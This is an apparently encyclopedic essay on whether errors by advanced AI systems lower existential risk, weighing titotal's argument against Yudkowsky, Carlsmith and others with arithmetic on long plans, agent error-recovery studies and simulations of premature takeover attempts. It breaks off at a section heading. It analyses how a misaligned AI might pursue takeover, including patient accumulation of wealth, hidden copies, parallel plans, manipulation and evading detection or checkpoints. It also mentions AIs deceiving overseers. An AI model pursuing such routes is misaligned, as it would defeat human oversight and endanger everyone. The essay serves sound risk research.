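# Whether the Fallibility of Advanced AI Systems Lowers Existential Risk

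## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or to some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The most discussed scenario is a takeover, in which one or more AI systems deliberately gain control that people cannot take back. Accounts of a takeover usually describe a system that is good at both making plans and carrying them out. Some writers object that even very capable systems will keep making mistakes, so an AI that tried to seize control would probably fail and alert people to the danger. Others disagree, and a few think the mistakes are themselves dangerous. The dispute is over whether the fallibility of advanced AI lowers existential risk and, if so, by how much.

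Highly capable people still make mistakes. A driver with no accidents in thirty years still sometimes locks the keys in the car. The mathematician Andrew Wiles first announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had a gap, which took him about a year to close. Wiles could try again after his mistake. Much of the dispute about AI depends on whether a system that had set out to take over the world could do the same, and whether humanity could.

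### The basic terms

An AI system is fallible if it is liable to err in belief, judgement or execution, however well it performs on average. Its performance at a task is superhuman if it does the task better than the best humans, regardless of how many errors it still makes. A superintelligence, the kind of system at the centre of most takeover scenarios, would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task.

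A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It makes a takeover attempt if it pursues those goals by trying to gain control that people could not take back. The attempt is premature if the system makes it before it is able to succeed. Most mistakes would make no difference, because a competent system would spot and repair them, as Wiles did. Only plan-ending errors could protect people. These are errors that the AI does not repair and that stop its plan, either directly or because people notice and act. The safety margin is the reduction in existential risk that someone credits to an AI's mistakes. A warning shot is a failure or limited disaster that shows people a larger danger while they can still do something about it.

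### One critical try

An older idea, that humanity gets only one critical try, conflicts with the hope that mistakes will help. On this view, the first attempt to keep control of a system able to defeat humanity must succeed, because nobody could try again after a failure. The idea is closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with his colleague Nate Soares. Both want the world to halt the race towards superintelligence.

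Yudkowsky set out the idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He grants that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but worries that what they learn will not apply to stronger ones. For instance, an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers may not appear until systems are capable enough to manage the deception, and a problem that developers patched at a low level of ability may come back at a higher one. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes the same point by distinguishing Before, when people have to align an AI that cannot yet kill them, from After, when it can and the alignment has to hold under different conditions. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to that of space probes.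 The engineers of the Viking 1 Mars lander gave themselves a way to correct mistakes after launch, but they still could not walk over to the lander and fix it as they could a car.

The phrase is not always used this carefully, and Carlsmith (2024) tried to define it in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. He ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which an AI has if it would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if it tried. A single AI might have this advantage, or a group might have it only by coordinating. Many AIs might also each grab power without coordinating and leave people with none. People would have little time to correct these grabs if they came within days of one another, but might deal with one before the next began if they came months apart. Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, such as the moon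 landing, by practising where the stakes are lower, and that they can learn from any failure that is not existential, such as when they catch an AI trying to take power.

His definition already accounts for the AI's mistakes, because it depends on whether the attempt *would succeed*. A system so error-prone that its attempt would fail does not have the advantage, however well it scores on tests. Fallibility therefore cannot protect anyone from a system that does have the advantage. It might, however, raise the level of ability a system needs to gain the advantage, and so lengthen the period in which attempts fail.

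An AI too may get only one critical try, because it risks being deleted if it moves openly against people and loses.

### The argument in numbered premises

The fullest case for the protective view comes from titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Scattered over several posts, it comes to roughly this:

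1. Advanced AI systems will keep making mistakes, including systems that outperform people at most tasks.
2. A takeover requires many difficult steps.
3. Some of the system's mistakes will stop the attempt or expose it.
4. People will notice, and will respond in time.
5. So existential risk is lower than it would be if the same systems were flawless.

In titotal's view, AI systems will keep making mistakes by default, because all complex software has bugs and all humans and animals have mental flaws. Anyone who expects AI to be an exception needs to give a reason. Developers do remove flaws, but mainly those that make the product worse. Nobody will debug the geopolitical judgement of a system built to run a paperclip factory, because errors there don't affect its work, just as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. A system also can't simply repair itself to perfection,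 since it has to use the same imperfect faculties to make the repairs. For example, a reasoner that starts out practically certain that the earth is flat will respond to contrary evidence by inventing larger conspiracies.

The difficulty of a takeover depends partly on how many hard steps it requires. In Yudkowsky's stock illustration, an AI gets onto the internet, orders custom proteins by post, persuades or bribes someone to mix them, and so obtains a microscopic factory whose products eventually kill everyone at once. By titotal's count, that route contains four or five wildly difficult steps. The deeper objection comes from computational physics. Solving the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly for even a handful of atoms would take more memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists approximate and then check the result by experiment. If a takeover includes steps of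 this sort, more thinking will not replace trial and error, which takes time and leaves traces. Yudkowsky, however, offers the illustration in the MIRI essay as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so the weakness of this one route would not show that every route is hard. He adds that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he hears this less often since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made so much progress on the problem.

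The argument depends most on its third premise, which assumes a gap between two levels of ability. According to titotal, a system needs one level to break out and attack people and a much higher level to win, so systems between the two would make premature attempts. Critics have replied that the gap may be narrow. Go programs went from beating some good players to beating the best in a matter of months, and a company that trains an AI to run a multinational business is giving it practice at strategy, persuasion, engineering and managing large organisations, which are much of what a takeover would need. titotal's counter-example is the self-driving car, which has taken far longer than its makers expected because rare events on real roads cannot be rehearsed at machine speed the way a board game can. Whether taking over the world is more like Go or more like driving is central to the disagreement,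 and neither side can settle it by analogy.

### Two benefits, not one

The argument identifies two benefits of an AI's failure, and they rest on different premises. The first is that the attempt itself fails. If the AI's biological experiment does not work, people are safe from that plan even if they never learn of it. The second is that the failure warns people, which helps only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts.

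A failed attempt by itself removes one danger on one occasion. Sceptics object that if this AI does not destroy the world, people will go on to build a more capable one, so the argument cannot stop at the first failure. In titotal's view, the warning that a failure gives answers this objection. An AI that killed ten million people before someone stopped it would bring regulation, research money and much closer monitoring, which would make the next system's task harder. If the task grows harder faster than the systems grow more able, no system will ever be capable enough. The argument depends heavily on this condition, which concerns governments and companies at least as much as it concerns AI.

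### Where the objections land

Some critics accept that AI will always make mistakes but deny that the mistakes will matter. One of them observes that Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and that this kind of fallibility does not help chimpanzees in their conflicts with humans. On this view, a superintelligence would make mistakes at the edge of its abilities, but defeating people would be well within them, so failures that could end its plan would be rare. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, go further and hold that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that give people a last-second chance to shut it down. This challenges the first premise as well as the third. They assert the claim there more than they argue for it, and it is partly a matter of definition, since an AI that people had stopped at the last second would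 hardly count as capable of killing everyone.

A different objection is that the errors would be serious but the AI would plan around them. A system that knows it cannot do a backflip will choose a plan without backflips, get someone to teach it under an innocent pretext, or wait. It might also launch a hundred plans at once when only one has to work. If so, the fact that an AI makes mistakes does not show that they will stop it. In reply, titotal says that some risky steps cannot be avoided. Nobody has a training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so at some point the system has to act without knowing whether it can succeed. Waiting is also risky because a rival AI or a shutdown may come first, and titotal has used a toy simulation to argue that the most overconfident system will move before the others.

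The fourth premise is a weak point because it requires people both to notice an AI's errors in time and to respond well. People may recognise an error only when it is too late to act on it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to find and fix the failures they can see, and a long run of such fixes would leave mostly failures that nobody can see. People who do notice an error may still respond badly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clear disaster to come from some much weaker AI, and expect people to blame it on something else, such as the terrorist who used the system. Kendiukhov, in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), warns that humanity's response to the threat may be extremely incompetent. Carlsmith expects that people may need powerful AI systems to watch and restrain other powerful AI systems. If all such systems are fallible, the ones keeping watch will also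 make errors, and those errors will help the systems they are supposed to restrain.

The remaining reply is that the conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. An AI could cause a catastrophe without attempting a takeover, by making a mistake while handling very dangerous technology. The main advocate of this reply is juggins, a writer on LessWrong (a discussion site for reasoning and AI risk), who agrees with titotal that superintelligent systems will keep failing and concludes that this will make them more dangerous. If juggins is right, an AI that makes mistakes poses less risk of deliberate takeover than a flawless one but more risk of accidents, so the lower takeover risk alone does not show that the total risk is lower.

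### Lower risk and negligible risk

Critics and defenders of the argument often misunderstand each other because "mistakes protect us" can mean either that mistakes lower the risk somewhat or that they make it negligible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flawless system's takeover attempt would certainly succeed and that a fallible system's attempt would fail three times in ten. That is a large reduction in risk by any ordinary standard, but it still leaves a 70% chance of losing everything.

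Both claims appear in titotal's writing. The modest one is that flaws in AI may give people enough time to get alignment good enough to avert extinction. The ambitious one is that almost no AGI will ever be able to conquer the world. An argument that some future superintelligence would not blunder counts against the ambitious claim but hardly affects the modest one, which concerns the weaker systems that come before it. Several critics concede part of the modest claim. Juggins allows that mistakes slightly reduce the danger of deliberate killing, but expects the reduction to become tiny in the long run because wiping out humanity would not stay difficult for a superintelligence for long. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe" to the question in their title. In the LessWrong discussion of their book, one commenter concedes that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway, for fear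 of stronger rivals to come, and so give people a warning, but insists that an AI with a 95% chance would still be a new situation.

The two claims also have different practical implications. If the margin is real but modest, people have to act to benefit from it, by watching for early attempts and preparing defences against AI systems that are not yet good enough to win, as titotal recommends. Only the ambitious claim would justify not doing this work.

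## How errors affect a long plan

The size of the safety margin depends on how errors add up over a plan. A small chance of error at each step can make a long plan almost certain to fail, or it can hardly matter, depending on what happens after an error. Both sides of the dispute rely on this simple arithmetic, mostly without writing it down.

### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a plan has n steps, the AI gets each one right with chance p, and a single mistake ruins the plan. If the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one does not change the chance of a mistake at another, the plan succeeds with chance pⁿ. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing a hundred steps. Its chance of completing a thousand is about 0.004%.

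This is the simplest argument for a safety margin, and it applies even to very capable systems. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error. Making the system ten times more reliable only lets it complete a plan ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The result depends heavily on the number of steps and the chance of success at each one. By titotal's count, Yudkowsky's route through custom proteins has four or five very hard steps. A plan with five steps has a 3% chance of success if each step has a 50% chance, but a 77% chance if each has a 95% chance. Dividing a plan into more steps without raising the chance of success at each one can also make it look hopeless, even if the plan is to buy a train ticket, which has dozens of steps if you count every keystroke.

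People also complete enormous projects despite making mistakes all the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which depends on contributions from about a billion people in a supply chain across many countries. Most of their mistakes get fixed or turn out not to matter, so the phones still get made.

### Most errors do not end the plan

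Let e be the chance of an error at each step and f the share of errors that are plan-ending. The chance of a plan-ending error at each step is then e times f, and the whole plan succeeds with chance (1 − ef)ⁿ. A system with a 1% error rate makes about ten errors in a thousand steps. If one error in twenty is plan-ending, its chance of success is about 61%. If only one in a hundred is, the chance is about 90%. With the error rate fixed at 1%, the chances for plans of different lengths are:

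| Steps in the plan | Every error ends the plan | 1 error in 20 ends it | 1 error in 100 ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.7% | 37% |

The system makes the same number of errors in every column, so the raw error rate is a poor guide to whether its plan will work. That depends on the rate of plan-ending errors. A collection of a chatbot's blunders shows that e is high, and its test scores show that e is low, but neither shows anything about f.

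The share f depends on how quickly the system notices a mistake, how much the mistake matters in that setting and whether anyone is watching, so it isn't a fixed property of the AI either. For example, a misspelt name does no harm in a draft but might expose a forged document.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a small model from which f can be calculated. In the model, a run of an AI system is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with chance q, and a contaminated run recovers with chance r or fails with chance b. A contaminated run therefore fails before it recovers with chance b/(b + r), which corresponds to f. The paper uses illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. If only r changes, a run of a hundred steps survives about 11% of the time when r is 0, 31% when r is 0.05, and 77% when r is 0.5.

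### How well AI agents repair their errors

Several studies from 2026 measured this kind of recovery in AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as editing files or clicking through a website. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labelled each step in many runs as right or wrong. In software engineering, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Agents rarely caught their first mistake. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so the run ended as if it had succeeded.

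Errors therefore come in clusters, and the independence assumption behind pⁿ is false. This doesn't clearly favour either side. If the software-engineering rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. A hundred-step run would then be free of mistakes about 0.7% of the time if errors were independent, and about 5% of the time if they were clustered, because clustering puts the same number of mistakes into fewer runs. But a run that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that part of the clustering may come from the tasks themselves, since a hard task will produce errors both before and after any given step.

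Recovering from errors seems to help an agent only when it recovers from all of them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. These are correlations, and agents may both recover and succeed more often on easier tasks. Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors overall, and there was little evidence that the experience helped with errors of a different type. If this pattern holds for stronger systems, they will be worst at recovering from types of error they have never made before.

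Some models correct few of their own errors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from only 18.74% of its wrong steps in tests for *ReflectPO* (2026), a method that trains models on examples of successful recovery. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about what the best systems can do.

In one comparison of three models in the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the strongest model fixed a smaller share of its errors than the weakest. The weakest, GPT-3.5, answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors unaided. The strongest answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7%. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are the hardest for it to detect. After corrections, the strongest model was still wrong on only about 5% of questions, against about 25% for GPT-3.5. Whether a plan works depends on the total number of errors left, which can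 fall even when a smaller share is fixed.

Outside help can also make up for weak self-repair. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, regularly saved copies of an agent's memory and its computer environment. After an error, the agent could go back to an earlier copy and try again with information about what had gone wrong. This raised success rates across several models and kinds of task. The method worked because the researchers controlled the environment and could restore it.

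### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used error correction to get a small language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could handle five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

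Instead of asking one model for the whole solution, the researchers made a separate call to the model for each move. Each call contained only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. They then sampled several answers and kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with chance p, and all its wrong answers agree with one another, the vote picks the right move with chance

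1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in a thousand per move and no voting, the system would almost never complete a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would let it finish about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time. The researchers used a lead of three. They also threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were signs that the model had become confused. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

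This is strong evidence against the simplest argument for a margin. A system can be reliable even if its components are not, because errors that it catches before acting have little effect. Engineers have known this about computer memory and communication for decades, and it now appears to be true of language models on at least one kind of task.

This result depends on the kind of task, though. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could devise one. Every move also had a single right answer, which the model usually found. When a model is wrong more often than right, voting can lower its accuracy. If it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its accuracy to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead lowers it to about 2%.

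Voting also depends on the samples making different mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. Yet one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting to settle, and they warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail. Voting cannot remove correlated errors, which many copies of a system make together, as when every copy answers that the earth is flat.

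### Steps that depend on people

Dealing with people lacks almost all the features that made the disk experiment work. The disks are fully visible, the rules never change, and a program can check each move. An AI trying to bribe a laboratory technician cannot see what the technician believes, and it has no list of right answers. It could write a hundred drafts of its message and let its copies vote on the best one, but the vote would only measure how far the copies agree. The AI can send the message only once, and if the technician becomes suspicious, it cannot start over. People also talk to each other, so a mistake with one person can spoil the AI's dealings with others.

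A mistake is thus more likely to end a plan that relies on deceiving people, though it will not always do so. Con artists get away with crude lies, and busy people overlook things or invent innocent explanations for them. Someone who receives a strange message from an AI may dismiss it as a glitch. How often people would react this way depends on people as much as on AI, and nobody has measured it for a plan of this kind.

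titotal's case rests on steps like these, such as the secret worldwide conspiracy that no AI could practise. In *The bullseye framework*, he expects a general AI to be especially flawed at things its makers never meant it to do. In terms of the formula, a takeover plan contains a few steps where p is low and where neither checking nor repair can raise it much.

Critics who expect a capable system to plan around such steps imagine a slower route. The system might earn money legally, make itself useful to companies, work its way into important parts of the economy and wait. Each step resembles ordinary business, which the system would have practised a great deal. Such a plan has many more steps but is not necessarily riskier. With invented figures, a plan of 2,000 steps has an 82% chance of success if each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a plan-ending error, while a plan of five steps with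 even odds at each has a 3% chance.

titotal partly accepts this. He considers it far more likely that an AI would build up wealth and power through a company or small country that thinks it is in control, and then use that organisation's laboratories, than that it would order proteins by post. He still expects an early AGI to fail at it, because the plan involves many unpredictable people and the AI loses if anyone discovers the plan before it is ready.

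The critics' reply also assumes that the AI knows its own weaknesses. A system that misjudges them may choose a plan that looks safe but contains a step it cannot perform. Even the patient route ends with a step nobody has rehearsed, because at some point the AI has to use its power against people who would resist. By then, however, it may have enough money, computers and allies to survive several mistakes, so patience can lower the chance that an error at this step ends the plan.

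### Prediction and steering

A system can practise a step without taking it by simulating it. A critic of the fallibility argument therefore expects an extremely capable system to make almost no mistakes. The system would work out how atoms behave, use that to build simulations of molecules that take little computing power, and continue upwards through cells to humans and the world. It would need surprisingly little data to fit a simulation, because the simulation's millions of parts follow the same rules.

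*Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson, gives a reason to doubt that this would work for everything. In chaotic systems, a small uncertainty about the present state grows exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days a simulation does worse than guessing from the historical climate of the place. More intelligence helps only a little. If the uncertainty doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days to the forecast, and a million times more precisely adds about twenty. Some uncertainty will always remain, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting state.

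The limit applies to any predictor, however intelligent. Heninger and Johnson think it probably applies to some important aspects of human behaviour, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They present this as an open question, because nobody knows whether chaos in neurons makes much difference to what a person does. They also accept that one can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system whose exact behaviour is unpredictable.

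The main reply in the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* is that an agent does not need to predict everything it wants to influence. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they build houses that shelter them whatever the weather. A good pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where it stays controllable. Human manipulators do quite well without predicting anyone's thoughts in detail. One commenter adds that chaotic systems are in a sense the easiest to steer, because someone who knows their state well enough can redirect them with a tiny push.

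Other commenters answer that steering a chaotic system requires continuous contact. An agent that loses contact soon loses control, so a person might escape an AI's influence by spending some time away from it. The system may also contain other agents who resist. If they notice changes and react quickly, they can undo the effects of a cleverer opponent who intervenes less often. They can also make some of their choices at random so that nobody can predict them.

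Chaos is therefore a serious problem for a plan that an AI writes in advance and leaves to run, but much less of one for a plan that the AI keeps adjusting, which relies less on prediction. However, adjusting a plan takes more messages and transactions, which give people more chances to notice what the AI is doing. How much this adds to the risk of detection depends on whether the activity looks unusual. A system that already talks to millions of people every day could often adjust its plans without standing out.

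### Making many attempts

If a single plan is too unreliable, an AI might try several. Suppose it makes k independent attempts, each with chance q of success, and only one has to work. The chance that they all fail is (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. One critic suggests that an AI could launch a hundred plans at once. If each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 99.4%, so on these assumptions even a very error-prone system would probably win.

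The formula no longer holds if a failed attempt can prevent later ones. Suppose the AI makes its attempts one after another, and each failure has a chance a of alerting people, who then prevent any more. If the AI keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, its overall chance of success is q/(q + (1 − q)a). With q at 5%, this gives 84% if one failure in a hundred alerts people, 34% if one in ten does, and 5% if every failure does, because the AI then gets only one attempt. Its chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether people notice its failures. A failed biological experiment may look like ordinary laboratory work, whereas investigators will look for the source of a failed attack on a power grid.

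Launching all the attempts at once avoids alerting people between them, but every plan then has to stay secret until the launch, so the serial formula applies again. If people have a 1% chance of discovering each of a hundred plans before the launch, and one discovery exposes them all, the AI reaches the launch undetected only 37% of the time.

An AI's attempts may all fail for the same reason. Copies of one system share its false beliefs, and if every plan rests on the same misjudgement of how governments would respond, making more such plans will not help. If there is a 50% chance that a shared mistake makes every plan fail, the AI's overall chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however many plans it launches. Different plans protect an AI much better than repeated ones, provided it can think of plans that do not depend on the same beliefs.

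### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

People, as well as the AI, can influence how many steps a plan takes. The best-known version of this idea comes from a 2023 article in the magazine Noema by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They argue that an AI would have to pass several visible stages before it could cause human extinction, and that people could step in at each one.

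The paper notes that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. It argues that AI currently does none of these things to people. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines ran the entire chain from mining to chip factories, and society would take many noticeable steps on the way to such an economy. An AI could also kill enormous numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that kind. In response to the objection that an AI could manipulate people into doing these things for it, the paper proposes teaching people to resist manipulation by AI and developing software against it, much as organisations already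 do against phishing.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in premises. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of control over the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's failure to switch it off. People can intervene at every checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

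Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints that come after the creation of a superintelligence unconvincing. Such a system could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but it would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter called for in 2023.

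Their criticism of the later checkpoints assumes a system that carries out all these measures competently. That is reasonable for a superintelligence as they define it, but titotal disputes that a real system would be so competent. A weaker AI that tried to hack a military network or hide copies of itself might well leave traces, so the later checkpoints could still work against it.

The conclusion that people *can* intervene is also much weaker than the conclusion that they *will*. By the serial formula, if people have an independent 30% chance of stopping the AI at each of five checkpoints, it passes all five only 17% of the time. But people's failures to stop the AI, like the AI's own errors, are probably correlated. Commercial competition that leads people to ignore one warning may lead them to ignore the next four as well, in which case five checkpoints give little more protection than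 one.

People can also remove checkpoints without meaning to. If millions of users give AI systems access to their email and bank accounts, a misaligned system no longer has to acquire that access. Companies would remove further obstacles by automating factories and power plants, probably for ordinary business reasons. A takeover may therefore require fewer difficult steps even if AI systems do not improve.

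The argument from dependence also has a gap. An AI that needs people to run power plants has a reason not to kill them, but no such reason to leave them in charge. Dependence therefore protects more against extinction than against a permanent loss of control, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

The critic who said that mistakes like Wiles's do not help chimpanzees was talking about the share of errors that matter. Humans can easily confine chimpanzees to a reserve, and chimpanzees cannot exploit the errors people make while doing it. If a superintelligence stood in the same relation to humans, it might make errors as often as we do, but they would almost never end its plan.

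Richards and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them surely more intelligent than plants. This shows that a species can destroy another without being more intelligent, though superior intelligence may still give an advantage.

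A reader of the online magazine The Argument gave a better counter-example in a comment. Humans want to eradicate *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, and are nowhere near doing so despite being enormously more intelligent. But the mosquito has huge numbers and breeds quickly, whereas humans breed slowly, as chimpanzees do. Humans also have not yet tried the most drastic methods. The example shows that a large advantage in intelligence can leave a task undone for a long time, but it doesn't show that humans would be equally hard to eradicate.

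The starting position matters too. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* illustrates this with StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. Even if a superintelligence always wins from equal positions, a change in the starting resources could make it unable to beat a mediocre player. Delaying the superintelligence by 30 seconds would probably let great human players win consistently. In a real conflict, humans would begin with nearly all the territory, factories and weapons, and with physical control of the computers the AI runs on. Chimpanzees never had a comparable advantage over humans. Humans' advantage over AI shrinks as people hand resources over to AI systems.

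The comparison also leaves out the consequences of failure. Humans gained power over chimpanzees through a very long process of trial and error, not one secret plan, and chimpanzees never responded to a failed hunt by studying human weapons or shutting down human villages. People might respond to an AI's failed attempt by studying its methods or shutting it down, so it can't count on as many tries. The comparison describes a contest in which the AI is already far ahead, but titotal expects mistakes to protect people earlier, while the AI is still gaining that lead.

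### Whether a system able to win would blunder

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to kill everyone "is not the sort of AI that makes clumsy mistakes." This might be a claim about how abilities develop, or it might be a definition, in which case we would learn nothing about AI from it.

If being able to kill everyone means that the attempt would succeed, the statement is true by definition, and replacing certainty with a probability doesn't help much. Suppose an AI counts as able to win if its plan has at least a 95% chance of success. To carry out a thousand-step plan, it must then average fewer than about one plan-ending error per 20,000 steps. This limit follows from the choice of 95% and would apply to any agent. It doesn't show how soon such a system will exist or how many systems that make more errors will come first.

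The claim is more substantive if it means that the abilities an AI needs for a takeover would also keep it from making clumsy mistakes. Something like this happens in games. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* cites the Go player Toshiro Kageyama, who described an expert amateur as someone who can play a whole game without making a mistake. Professionals start from that level, and neither side makes errors that the other can exploit. A system that is good at planning should also be good at checking its plans, so the two abilities may well grow together.

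But Go players reach that standard by playing thousands of games, most of which they can lose without serious consequences. Their progress is not evidence that they would be equally reliable at something they had never practised. The claim is therefore more plausible for the parts of a takeover that resemble an AI's ordinary work, such as writing software or negotiating contracts, than for the rest.

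*Will there be warning shots?* also suggests that weaker systems might not fail conspicuously, because ability may have to pass a threshold before it produces any visible result. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

The history of travel to the moon fits this less well. In 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the crew of Apollo 1, when NASA was, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, already close to having a working rocket. Six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the moon did so. So an organisation can make a terrible mistake shortly before it becomes able to succeed. But NASA could rehearse openly and was allowed to continue after the fire, while a misaligned AI would have to hide its rehearsals and might not survive a comparable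 accident. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to wait until it was ready, if it could tell when it was ready.

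## When an AI that may fail would act

A misaligned AI that waits until it is ready gives people no early warning, so the safety margin depends partly on whether AI systems can tell when they are ready. They would find this hard, because they could not openly test their predictions of how governments will react or whether their weapons will work. Some systems will misjudge when they are ready, and people will find out first about the ones that act too soon.

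### The most overconfident AI moves first

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, used a toy simulation to see how early the first attempt might come. The title refers to a player in a staged video from the online game World of Warcraft, who charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning the attack and gets everyone killed.

The simulation contains a thousand hostile AIs, all secretly preparing to take over the world. Each needs ten years of preparation to have, say, an 80% chance of winning, but none knows this. Each independently estimates how long it needs and attacks when that time is up. The estimates are normally distributed around ten years with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve years.

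These AIs' estimates are right on average, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest estimate. Over many runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never close to ten. titotal considers the two-year spread generous to the AIs, since people's answers to similar questions vary far more. If the estimates varied over orders of magnitude, some AI might attack immediately.

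The effect weakens when there are fewer AIs. With ten, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years, though the first attacker was still almost never ready. Each AI has an even chance of guessing too low, so the chance that none of the ten does is 1 in 1,024. With three AIs it is one in eight, the only case in which titotal found a decent chance of a first attack on time. He puts the chance of an attack four or more years early about as high, although his assumptions imply a figure nearer 7%. He doubts that there will be so few plotters, because he counts each version of a model as a separate AI. An early version might rebel and get its company shut down before it can build the version that would have won. He thinks the same reasoning applies less strongly to people who want to seize power with the help of AI, because few people want to rule the world.

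Real systems would not all start at once, so in another version of the simulation they appear one after another over five years. Each AI needs one year of preparation instead of ten, and the standard deviation of its estimate is one year instead of three. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker acted 7.6 years too early. The last AI to appear would not be ready until about year six, and by then an earlier one had usually attacked.

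The AIs won when titotal stretched the releases over fifty years. Over that period, the preparation they needed fell from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates fell from ten years to about five weeks. An early system that underestimates the preparation by thirty years would still wait until year 70, after the last systems are ready at about year 51. When he reduced the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again, because the same early system would move at year 40. An AI can therefore win in this model if abilities improve quickly and the early errors are small compared with the time a takeover needs. titotal thinks this unlikely, and adds that such a long wait would give people more time to uncover the plots.

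These results only show when an AI would attack, and an attack that comes too early may still succeed. Its chance depends on how quickly the AI gains strength before the ten years are up. Suppose the chance of success climbs steeply near the end, from 50% at 8.6 years to 80% at ten. An AI that attacks at 3.8 years then has a chance of less than 1%. But if the chance rises quickly at first and levels off towards the same 80%, an attack at 3.8 years could succeed about 46% of the time. Both curves are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on how the chance of success grows over time, which titotal's simulation leaves out. He argues that an AI that forecasts badly will probably also be bad at conquest, which would lower the chance on either curve.

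### The same problem in auctions

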